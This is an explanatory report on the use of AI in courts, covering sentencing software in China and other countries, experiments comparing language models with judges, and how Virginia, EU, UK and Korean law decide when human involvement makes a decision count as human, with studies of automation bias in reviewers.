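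Estonia planned to automate its payment orders, which let a creditor collect an undisputed debt. About half the country's civil cases go through this procedure. Software already generated and sent the documents without a signature, and the ministry thought the whole procedure could run by itself because it has few steps. A debtor who objects can stop it. Criminal courts have no similar group of cases in which everyone agrees on the facts and the punishment, although guilty pleas to minor traffic offences come close.

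### What Shanghai's 206 System does

Chinese courts have used sentencing software since 2006, when a district court in Shandong province introduced a program it had developed with a technology company. The best-known system today is Shanghai's 206 System, which the city's High People's Court built with the AI company iFlyTek. More than 400 officials from the courts, prosecution and police advised about 300 iFlyTek staff on the legal standards. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025) describes what the system does with a case:

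1. It checks whether the file contains every piece of evidence that the rules require.
2. It analyses the facts, identifies the legal issues, and recommends the laws and sentencing guidelines that apply.
3. It predicts a sentence from past cases and recommends it to the judge or prosecutor.

For the third step, the system learns from three figures in each past case. The statutory punishment is the range the law allows, the benchmark punishment is the starting point for that crime, and the declared punishment is the sentence the court announced. It also extracts the circumstances that might have moved the sentence up or down from the benchmark, so that it can estimate how courts usually sentence similar cases.

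The evidence check may be the more valuable part. Official media reported that the system addressed three causes of wrong verdicts: weak or illegal evidence, too little examination of it, and differences between the officials who handle cases. In 2019 a Shanghai police officer said that the software made it impossible for police to omit or fabricate evidence. A checklist can catch an omission and confirm that a file contains a signed confession, but it can't confirm that the suspect signed it freely.

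Some other Chinese courts use simpler tools. In a drunk-driving case, a judge selects factors such as the blood alcohol level and the cost of the damage, and the software displays the average sentence in similar cases. The judge may disregard it.

### Xiao Baogong and the prosecutor's proposal

In China, prosecutors and judges use the Xiao Baogong Intelligent Sentencing Prediction System, which compares the details of a case with earlier judgments and suggests a penalty. They are free to reject its suggestions.

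The prosecutor's use of the system may influence the sentence more than the judge's does. Since 2018, Chinese law has required courts to generally adopt the sentence a prosecutor proposes if the defendant pleads guilty and accepts the punishment. If a prosecutor copies the software's figure into the proposal, the judge may not know that software produced it. The prosecutor and the judge could each reject the figure, but both have a reason to accept it.

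### What China's top court reserves to judges

China's Supreme People's Court issued its main guidance on AI in December 2022. The guidance encourages courts to use AI throughout a case, from reviewing evidence to drafting documents, but forbids AI to decide any case in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. Judges remain responsible for their decisions, and anyone using a court's AI service may opt out.

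The threshold is firm, but its enforcement is weak. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice notes that the guidance is a policy document, not an enforceable regulation, and sets no penalty for ignoring it, although judges can face discipline under general law. The guidance also doesn't specify whether courts must tell the parties that they used AI, so defendants may be unable to challenge a recommendation because they don't know about it.

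The same guidance set a goal for every court to use AI by the end of 2025. Reported time savings in the island province of Hainan help explain the appeal. The High People's Court there uses software to extract key facts and help draft judgments. The court reportedly produces judgments in less than half the time, writes them in 70% less time, and drafts procedural documents in up to 90% less. These figures seem to come from a 2019 article in China Daily, a state newspaper, so they predate today's language models. They also measure only speed. To judge the quality of the drafts, we would need to know how often judges corrected them and how often higher courts overturned the resulting judgments.

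### England, Brazil and Colombia

In June 2026 the UK government announced a pilot of AI assistants for judges in the Crown Court, which hears the most serious criminal cases in England and Wales. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, the assistants will summarise documents, research the law and identify cases that are ready for trial. The Ministry of Justice promised "highly controlled" tests and said AI would have no part in judicial decisions.

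Juries decide guilt in contested Crown Court trials, so even software that replaced the judge would not convict anybody. But if software that sorts cases by readiness wrongly marks one as unready, the defendant may spend longer in jail before trial. AI guidance for English judges makes them personally responsible for whatever appears in their name. Its 2025 version advised against using AI tools for legal research that a judge can't independently verify. The new assistants will therefore save less time on research than on summaries, unless judges stop checking the results.

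Brazil has more detailed rules. Resolution 615, which its National Justice Council adopted in March 2025, lets judges use generative AI as an aid but not to make decisions autonomously. The judge must check and revise its output and remains fully responsible for the ruling. Brazil also bans courts from basing rulings on AI predictions of crime or reoffending drawn from someone's personality or behaviour, similar to the ban India has proposed. Judges may choose whether to mention in a ruling that AI helped to write it, but the court's internal system must record the use automatically, so auditors can find out about it even if the defendant never does.

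In August 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled on a judgment that included a judge's questions to ChatGPT and its answers. The judge, in Cartagena, had ruled for an autistic child in a dispute over whether a health insurer could charge fees for the child's therapy. The Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because the judge had consulted ChatGPT only after reaching and justifying the decision. It also called for national guidelines and said that AI must not replace human reasoning. Checking whether the judge decided before consulting AI is sensible but hard to do, since the judge is usually the only witness.

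### The American immunity ruling

T. Matthew Phillips, an American lawyer representing himself in his divorce case, tried to sue Mari Parlade, a family court judge in Nevada, for allegedly letting AI decide. According to Yona, in *No Can Sue*, Parlade had denied five of his motions, finding that they lacked a required heading. Phillips replied that the heading was there, just not in capital letters, and argued that only software would have missed it.

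That is thin evidence, since a hurried clerk could make the same mistake. According to the US District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025), this was also at least the tenth federal case that Phillips had brought over alleged misconduct related to state courts, and none had succeeded.

On August 12, 2026, federal judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the lawsuit without deciding whether Parlade had used AI. Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial* (2026) quotes the opinion. Judges have absolute immunity from civil liability unless they clearly lack all jurisdiction or their act isn't judicial. Phillips argued that a ruling made "without any discretionary human thought" wasn't a judicial act. Navarro disagreed because issuing a ruling is "clearly a normal judicial function", the dispute concerned a case before Parlade, and nobody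 alleged that the events took place outside Parlade's chambers.

Navarro thus considered what kind of act it was, not how much thought went into it. By this reasoning, a judge who actually let software decide a criminal case would also be safe from a damages claim. But the opinion doesn't make such delegation lawful. A higher court could still overturn the ruling and a disciplinary body could punish the judge, but only if someone found out.

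### When does the draft become the decision?

Some judges in Los Angeles use a program called Learned Hand to prepare tentative rulings. The Daily Journal reports that court officials require judges to review and edit the drafts. Review is essential, but edits are weak evidence of it, because a judge can make small changes without reading the file, and a good draft may need no changes.

Suppose two judges sign the same unedited AI draft. One read the case file first, decided on an eight-month sentence, and then found the same term in the draft. The other started with the draft and thought eight months sounded about right. Their judgments are identical, but the second judge left most of the decision to the software. The draft determined which facts that judge considered, and if it omitted an alibi witness, the judge could not tell from reading it.

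In the worst case, nobody checks the AI's draft. In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued an order temporarily blocking a state law on diversity programmes. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and cited declarations from four people who did not appear in the record. Wingate explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft, which did not go through the usual review. Even the corrected order cited a case that doesn't exist. In October 2026 an appeals court threw out Wingate's later injunction and gave the case to another judge, but imposed no sanction.

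The state's lawyers had pointed out errors within two days of the first order. A defendant without a lawyer would probably not have noticed that a cited case was invented.

Sentencing software can also influence judges who do read the file, especially if they must explain why they depart from its range. In Jiangsu province, a court platform compares the judge's sentence with a predicted one and issues a warning if they differ by more than a fixed threshold. For example, if the threshold were 20% and the predicted sentence 12 months, a sentence of 15 months would trigger a warning but 14 would not. The warning is advice if only the judge sees it, but if a supervisor also sees it or the judge must write a justification, 14 months becomes the easier choice even when 15 is right.

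English judges already have to justify unusual sentences, because they must follow sentencing guidelines unless doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice. But the people who write those guidelines consult the public and can explain why burglary of a home deserves more than burglary of a shop. A range computed from past judgments only describes what courts have done. If courts have been too harsh on one kind of offender, the range will be too harsh as well, and judges who follow it will add more harsh sentences to the data.

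Courts could reduce this pressure by making judges give reasons for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting it, though software can write those reasons too.

### How language models compare with judges

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) is the closest experiment to a criminal judgment. It gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. In the case, a general had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether prosecutors had to prove that this support was "specifically directed" at the crimes.

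The researchers had made four versions of the case. The precedent, an earlier ruling by the same tribunal, favoured either upholding the conviction or overturning it. The general was either remorseful and active in reconciliation, or unrepentant and contemptuous of the tribunal. That difference was supposed to be legally irrelevant. GPT-4o decided each version 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences Posner and Saran report.

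| Precedent favours | Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Overturning | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Overturning | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The first two rows show that when precedent favoured conviction, the judges upheld the convictions of every unsympathetic defendant but only 40% of the sympathetic ones. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. GPT-4o treated the two defendants almost alike, and Posner and Saran conclude that it applied precedent correctly and was a competent judge.

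The last two rows suggest that conclusion is too generous. When precedent favoured the defendant, GPT-4o still upheld the conviction in 38 of 50 runs. This wasn't necessarily a legal error, because the precedent was persuasive rather than binding. The judges upheld the conviction even more often. But defendants have reason to worry about a system that follows precedent almost always when the precedent favours the prosecution and only about a quarter of the time when it favours the defence. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may be biased towards upholding lower courts' decisions.

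The comparison has other weaknesses. Each version had only six to ten judges, who had an hour to decide. GPT-4o couldn't process the full trial judgment and precedent, so it worked from its own summaries. And running one model 25 times shows how much its answers vary, but isn't equivalent to asking 25 judges with different experience.

Newer models do better, at least on an easier question. In a second experiment, reported in *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a civil case about a car accident that 61 federal judges had decided. The task was to choose between the law of Kansas, which would limit the injured woman's compensation for pain and similar harms to $250,000, and the law of Nebraska, which would allow the full $750,000. GPT-5 chose the legally expected answer in all 200 runs, while the judges chose it 52% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, but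 some older models did slightly worse than the judges.

The judges' 52% doesn't mean that they got the law wrong in almost half the cases. In some versions, they had to choose the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which leaves room for judgement. They also seem to have disliked the limit on compensation, which they applied in 31% of cases when the expected answers required it in 46%. Some may have bent the law to help a badly injured woman, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether doing so is a mistake or a virtue.

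Neither experiment asked a model to decide whether a witness was lying or how long someone should spend in prison, and most criminal cases depend on one of these questions. The models also read tidy written arguments from both sides, whereas in a real court one side may have a much better lawyer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a way to study the effect of this imbalance by giving 20 model set-ups the same cases with arguments by AI advocates of differing ability.

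### Is a defendant owed a human judge?

The case for AI judges starts with the faults of human judges. If the general's remorse was legally irrelevant, it should not have changed the outcome, and a defendant who makes a poor impression can fairly object when judges let remorse affect their decisions. In theory, software could apply the same standard to everyone.

A language model can reach different rulings on the same case. Given the same file 25 times, GPT-4o upheld the conviction 18 times and overturned it seven times. In a 2025 study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, which Posner and Saran cite, some models gave unstable answers to as many as half of the legal disputes, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. GPT-5's perfect score suggests that this problem is shrinking. But if all courts used one perfectly consistent model, they would all repeat its mistakes, and an appeal to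 the same model would be unlikely to correct them.

Delay is a more urgent argument for using AI. A defendant who waits two years for trial may lose a job, a home or contact with their children, and may turn out to be innocent. In the Daily Journal's *Beyond chatbots*, one contributor argues that California needs more judges, but should also consider letting AI participate more directly in deciding cases, with judges responsible for every final decision. But faster drafting helps only when cases are waiting for a judge, not when they are waiting for a witness, a courtroom or a defence lawyer. Courts can also save much of the same time by using software to organise the file, without letting it decide anything.

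The argument for a human judge can't rest on accuracy alone, because models may eventually make fewer errors than judges. In the ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*, Louisiana appeals judge Scott Schlegel says it is "part of the social contract" for a human to struggle through a decision. A criminal conviction publicly blames someone for a wrong, and the person condemned can reasonably expect the blame to come from someone who understands what prison means and can be held to account for imposing it.

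Human judges can also recognise when a rule produces an injustice its drafters didn't foresee. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, its answers often mentioned the general's later work for reconciliation but treated it as irrelevant. That was defensible in an appeal about the definition of a crime. But remorse is often a lawful reason for leniency at sentencing, and these experiments don't show whether a model would give it proper weight. Posner and Saran also warn that strict rule-following could endanger the rule of law if judges' departures from the rules help the law develop and keep public support.

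A right to a human judge protects a defendant much less if the judge only signs what the software wrote. If defendants have a strong claim to human judgement, they also have a strong claim to know what the software recommended and to challenge it before the judge decides. China's guidance doesn't require courts to disclose the recommendation, and Brazil leaves disclosure to the judge.

One compromise would be to let defendants choose a quick AI verdict, with a right to a full human rehearing. This resembles Estonia's payment orders, where an objection stops the automatic process. The compromise might work for small fines, but a defendant in jail would hardly be choosing freely, because an innocent person might accept almost any procedure that offered an earlier release.

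## What must a person do for a decision to count as human?

What a person must do depends on the wording of the law. Virginia's statute requires a judge to be involved in the decision but doesn't specify how much. In the UK, the involvement must be "meaningful". EU data-protection law can treat a computed score as the decision itself if the person who receives it nearly always follows it. The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act focus instead on whether people are in a position to oversee the system.

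One example can be used to compare all these tests. A judge decides bail using a risk score that comes with a recommendation to release or detain. The judge follows every recommendation and signs each order within seconds, without reading the file.

### Virginia changed one sentence

Since July 1, 2025, the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) has required the judge or other responsible official to make each decision about a criminal offender from pretrial detention to parole, including those on prosecution, verdict and sentence. The law defines an AI tool as any machine-based system or algorithm that analyses data and generates recommendations or predictions. This definition clearly covers formulas that assign fixed points, like the PSA, while India's draft may not.

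LegiPlex's *Virginia House Bill HB1642* (2025) gives both the enacted text and the version the legislature first passed. The earlier version barred any decision made "solely on the basis of a recommendation or prediction" from an AI tool. Governor Glenn Youngkin sent the bill back with changes in March 2025, and the legislature accepted them unanimously. The enacted text instead bars any decision made "without the involvement of a human decision-maker".

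The judge who never reads the file would have broken the law under the earlier wording, because the recommendation is the only basis for each order. The same judge probably complies with the enacted wording, because a human decision-maker received the recommendation and signed the order, and the text doesn't require any particular amount of thought.

Another sentence of the law requires the decision to be "made" by the judge, so a defence lawyer could still argue that the judge didn't really make it. That argument was available under both versions. It would succeed only if a court took "made" to mean that the judge must weigh the case, not just issue the order.

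The new wording is stricter about decisions made without any human involvement. Suppose a jail's software automatically releases anyone who has both a low score and a minor charge. Under the earlier text, the software's owner could have argued that the charge was a second basis for release, so the decision didn't rest "solely" on a prediction. The enacted text clearly forbids this arrangement because no person is involved. *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes*, an article in the court reporters' magazine JCR, describes the governor's change as requiring human oversight. That is accurate for the jail's software, but the change also removed the clearest protection against a judge who accepts a prediction without scrutinizing it.

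The earlier protection would have been hard to enforce because a judge could cite the seriousness of the charge as a second basis. Both versions let defendants challenge the use of a recommendation only in ways the law already permits, so neither gives them a new right to see how the tool works.

### The EU's rule on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies when three conditions are met:

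1. There is a decision about a person.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing of data, which includes profiling.
3. The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The article works as a ban even if nobody invokes it, although it is called a right. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The person must then be able to give their side, contest the result and have a human intervene.

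The rules are stricter for health data, which a solely automated decision may use only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A European clinic that lets software pass retinal photographs as normal without a doctor would therefore probably need that consent or such a law, even if the software has a CE mark.

The word "solely" in Article 22 raises the same doubt as it does in the EU's ban on predicting individual crime. If one glance from a person were enough, organisations could avoid the article by hiring someone to click "approve". Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes how the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), addressed this when Britain still applied the EU text. The ICO warned that decisions might count as solely automated if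 reviewers routinely agreed with the system and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs. It also wanted reviewers to have the authority to overrule the system without fear of a penalty.

This approach puts the burden of proof on the organisation, which must keep evidence that its reviewers do their job. In Virginia, a defendant would have to show that the judge wasn't involved, usually without any record of how long the judge spent on the case.

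Police and other criminal justice authorities follow a separate EU law, Directive 2016/680. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. Only EU or national law can authorise an exception, and that law must at least give the person a right to human intervention. Consent is not an exception, which makes sense because a suspect in a police station is hardly free to refuse.

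### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in court papers as OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. The company told her her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions, an argument the maker of almost any advisory system could use.

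The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that the term "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's scoring met the second condition because it was automated profiling. The third depended on how lenders used the score. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. Because lenders "draw strongly" on it, the score itself significantly affected the applicant. It therefore counted as a solely automated decision, which is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies.

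The CJEU was worried about a gap in the law. If only the lender counted as making the decision, SCHUFA would not have to give the applicant meaningful information about the logic behind her score. The lender couldn't give it either, because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. Eric Loomis also couldn't find out how COMPAS calculated his score, and the Wisconsin court left the formula secret. The European ruling lets people demand an explanation from the company that produced the score.

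This reasoning applies well to the judge who signs every recommendation, because a bad score leads to detention in every case. The ruling doesn't directly cover criminal courts, since it interprets the GDPR, not the police directive. But the two laws have similar wording, so a European defendant could plausibly ask a court to extend the ruling to criminal cases.

As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the outcome depended on a factual finding about how lenders behaved. Two identical scores could therefore have different legal status if users nearly always follow one but often don't follow the other. A software company may not know how often its customers follow its score.

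It can also be hard to tell whether people rely on a score or merely agree with it. If judges release 95% of the people a tool recommends for release, they may be deferring to the tool, or they may have wanted to release nearly all of those people anyway. The best evidence would come from cases where the file contradicts the score, such as a man who scores high because he missed two hearings but was in hospital on both dates. If judges detain people like him as often as others with the same score, they are probably relying on the score.

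The CJEU also stressed that the case involved three parties: the applicant, the agency and the lender. A hospital that runs its own software can't claim that another company holds the explanation, so the worry about a gap in legal protection would matter less there. It would be harder to argue that the software's score is a separate decision, and a court would look more closely at what the hospital's doctors did with the score.

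### What an overseer must be able to do under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act doesn't classify decisions as human or automated. It requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
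- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

A radiologist using software that marks tumours on X-rays might need to know that the maker never tested it on children, see which part of the image triggered a mark, and be able to delete the mark. The hospital would need a way to switch the software off if a new scanner made it unreliable. An off switch is less useful for a bail score, because the judge has already seen it by the time anyone doubts it.

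Another article of the act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A court that gave this oversight to a junior clerk who wasn't allowed to disagree with the system's output would not meet the requirement.

Everything on the list is something a person must be able to do. The judge who never reads a file might have a clear display, good training and an override button, and never use any of them. The risk-scoring system could still comply with Article 14, because its maker made oversight possible.

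The article also does not generally require a person to approve each output. The oversight it requires depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it. ChestLink, which reports normal X-rays by itself, could arguably comply if radiologists monitored its results and could correct a report or stop the software. National rules on who signs a report would then still be the more important limit on its use.

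Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes matching faces on a street camera with a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on any match until at least two people with the right competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A false match could lead to the arrest of the wrong person, and the second check helps prevent this only if the second person examines the images before learning what the first concluded.

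However, EU or national lawmakers can remove the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A government could therefore exempt the police, whose mistakes are among the most serious.

### The new dates and the position of medical devices

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as risk scores for courts and police, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

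The European Commission proposed a delay that would end once standards were available. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, insisted on fixed dates.

Many systems will have even longer to comply. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. If one unit was lawfully sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A police force that installs a risk score in 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years before Article 14 applies, and a private clinic could use an unchanged diagnostic program indefinitely. This gives makers a reason to sell early and then avoid major improvements.

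Medical devices remain under the AI Act. Parliament had wanted to move all the product laws to a part of the act where the main duties don't apply directly, but the final amendment moved only machinery. When medical AI counts as high-risk, the outside body that assesses it under European device law must therefore also check it against the AI Act's requirements, including Article 14.

A new provision may still let the Commission limit some of those requirements, including human oversight, where a product's own safety law gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection doesn't fall. The Commission must set out these limits by August 2, 2027, and Parliament or the Council can block them. European device law already requires makers to manage risks, but it has no article on human oversight as detailed as Article 14, so the Commission would find it difficult to justify removing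 the oversight duty altogether.

### The UK test: was the involvement meaningful?

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the rule, which has been fully in force since February 5, 2026, must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

For most data, the act also allows organisations to make significant decisions automatically, which the EU prohibits by default. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Health data are still restricted much as they were under the GDPR, so when DERM clears a mole without a dermatologist, the NHS probably needs the patient's explicit consent or a legal basis that serves a substantial public interest.

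The act doesn't define "meaningful", but the regulator has proposed a definition. In draft guidance from March 2026, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a person must:

- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
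- take into account the relevant data behind the decision.

A person must do this in every case, before the decision takes effect. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count. Spot checks aren't enough either, because some decisions would go unchecked, and the law still treats the decisions as automated. By this standard, only the first phase of Utah's prescription trial could count as human decision-making, since doctors in the later phases review renewals only afterwards, if at all.

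The judge in the example has the authority to change each order and may be well trained, but fails the test by signing without reviewing the case or considering the data, which is what the ICO calls a "token gesture".

The guidance covers hospitals and most businesses but not the police, whose rules are in the amended *Data Protection Act 2018*. Those rules use the same phrase about meaningful human involvement but cover only decisions that are adverse to the person. Software that automatically released suspects would fall outside them, even if it released someone dangerous.

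Second, police can withhold all the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, as long as a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. For example, software might select a suspect for closer investigation without the suspect ever finding out. An officer would have to reconsider the decision, but without hearing the suspect's side.

The intelligence services have a much weaker test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process has no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer had that opportunity and ignored it. This strengthens the case for reading "meaningful" strictly elsewhere, because Parliament evidently knew how to write a test that requires only an opportunity to intervene.

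With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations stating that a particular kind of human involvement is or isn't meaningful. A future government could use this power to require a minimum review, or to declare that a quick approval is enough. The regulator's definition was still a draft in March. The law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected a final version later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice.

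According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, the ICO found that many employers described their hiring tools as decision support, but the evidence suggested that often nobody was meaningfully involved in the decisions. A hospital or police force can't rely on the word "advisory" in a contract if its staff approve whatever the software recommends.

### South Korea requires a way to intervene

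South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, regulates "high-impact" AI, a category similar to the EU's high-risk one. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists healthcare services, medical devices and the analysis of biometric data for criminal investigations or arrests as high-impact uses. The list doesn't name bail or sentencing, although a risk score might fall under a broader entry for evaluations that significantly affect a person's rights.

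Businesses that provide high-impact AI must have a mechanism for human intervention and supervision, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). They must also provide a meaningful explanation of the system's results and the main criteria behind them. As with the EU's Article 14, the duty is to put oversight arrangements in place, so a hospital could have a named supervisor and a working override while its doctors approved every output without reading it.

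The US International Trade Administration reports that the government has promised to generally put off investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human-rights violations.

### One rubber-stamped order under each test

The table shows how each law's wording would apply to the judge who signs every recommendation without reading the file. It does not consider whether each law covers bail hearings, and several answers are predictions about how a court would interpret wording that has not been tested.

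| Test | What matters | Does the judge's signature make the decision human? |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, earlier wording | Whether the AI's recommendation was the only basis | No, so the order would be unlawful |
| Virginia, enacted wording | Whether a human decision-maker was involved | Probably yes |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether the decision was solely automated | Probably not, so the order needs a legal exception |
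| SCHUFA judgment | How strongly the judge relies on the score | No, because the score is itself the decision |
| EU police directive, Article 11 | Whether the decision was solely automated | Probably not, so a law must authorise it |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Whether people can understand, override and stop the system | The article doesn't settle this, and the system may comply |
| UK, general and police rules | Whether the human involvement was meaningful | No, but the order may be lawful with safeguards |
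| UK, intelligence services | Whether a person had an opportunity to affect the decision | Yes |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Whether there is a mechanism for people to intervene | The act doesn't settle this, and the provider may comply |

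## Do human reviewers catch the system's errors?

Reviewers catch some of an AI system's errors, but in most experiments they miss many others and overturn some correct outputs. The UK regulator's draft guidance requires a reviewer to have authority, training and the relevant data. A doctor can have all three and still accept a wrong answer because it cites a convincing source. Judges depart from risk scores more readily, but doing so often doesn't improve their decisions.

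### What a reviewer has to achieve

Suppose a system gets 5% of cases wrong, and its reviewers catch 40% of those errors but wrongly overturn 2% of the correct outputs. In 1,000 cases, the system makes 50 errors and the reviewers catch 20 of them, leaving 30. The reviewers also wrongly overturn 19 of the 950 correct outputs, so the total number of errors falls only from 50 to 49.

The table applies the same reviewers to a worse system and a better one.

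| System's error rate | Errors per 1,000 cases without review | Caught | Added | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 18 | 78 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 20 | 26 |

With the best system, human review more than doubles the number of errors, because reviewers have few errors to correct and many correct outputs that they can wrongly change. Review adds as many errors as it removes when the system errs in about 4.8% of cases. A hospital's reviewers could therefore go from reducing errors to increasing them after a software update makes the system more accurate, even though they work exactly as before.

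This count treats all errors as equally serious. If the 20 caught errors are missed tumours and the 19 added ones are unnecessary scans, the review is well worth having. A hospital or court therefore needs to know how many errors of each kind its reviewers catch and how many they add. Utah's agreement rates for prescription renewals don't include either number, because they don't show who was right.

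### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that researchers in Pakistan ran in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the AI.

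Doctors given sound AI advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice on some cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice, so the loss on the flawed cases was probably about twice as large. No group worked without AI, so some of the gap may reflect the help the second group missed rather than harm from the flawed advice.

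Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* by having doctors answer first. They gave 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering, the doctors saw the answer from an AI system called CORA and its sources. They judged whether the sources supported the answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

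That is a good result for AI as an adviser, but the same data reflect less well on doctors as reviewers. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%).

| Doctor's final answer | When CORA was right | When CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 577 | 31 |
| Wrong | 67 | 61 |

The doctors avoided 34% of CORA's errors but gave a wrong answer in 10% of the cases it had got right. CORA alone would have made 92 errors, and the doctors made 128 with its help. The comparison may favour CORA, because the questions came from public tests that could have been in its language model's training data and because the doctors had no patient to examine.

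The sources strongly influenced the doctors. In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. Doctors who thought none of the sources supported CORA kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, but those who saw support in at least one source kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, but they raise a doubt about the American rule that exempts some software from device regulation if a doctor can review the basis for its advice. Checking the basis helps when the sources plainly don't fit the answer, but it can persuade a doctor to give up a correct diagnosis when they seem to fit.

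In another experiment, AI support made pathologists more accurate overall at estimating the share of cancerous cells in a tissue sample. But on the most important question, whether that share exceeded 25%, it led them to change more right judgements than wrong ones. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that the pathologists switched to the AI's side of the 25% line in 67 of 560 assessments with AI support, correcting 29 wrong judgements but making 38 right ones wrong.

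An older experiment found a much larger effect. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that the researchers had written themselves but attributed to a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly.

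| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group graded more than half of the mammograms wrongly when the suggestion was wrong.

An approved product should make far fewer errors than these researchers planted, so the experiments exaggerate the total harm doctors would do by following it. In the Swedish mammography trial, which used real software, radiologists with AI support found more cancers than those without it. But reviewers may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searching images of luggage for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

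### Does working with AI weaken the reviewer?

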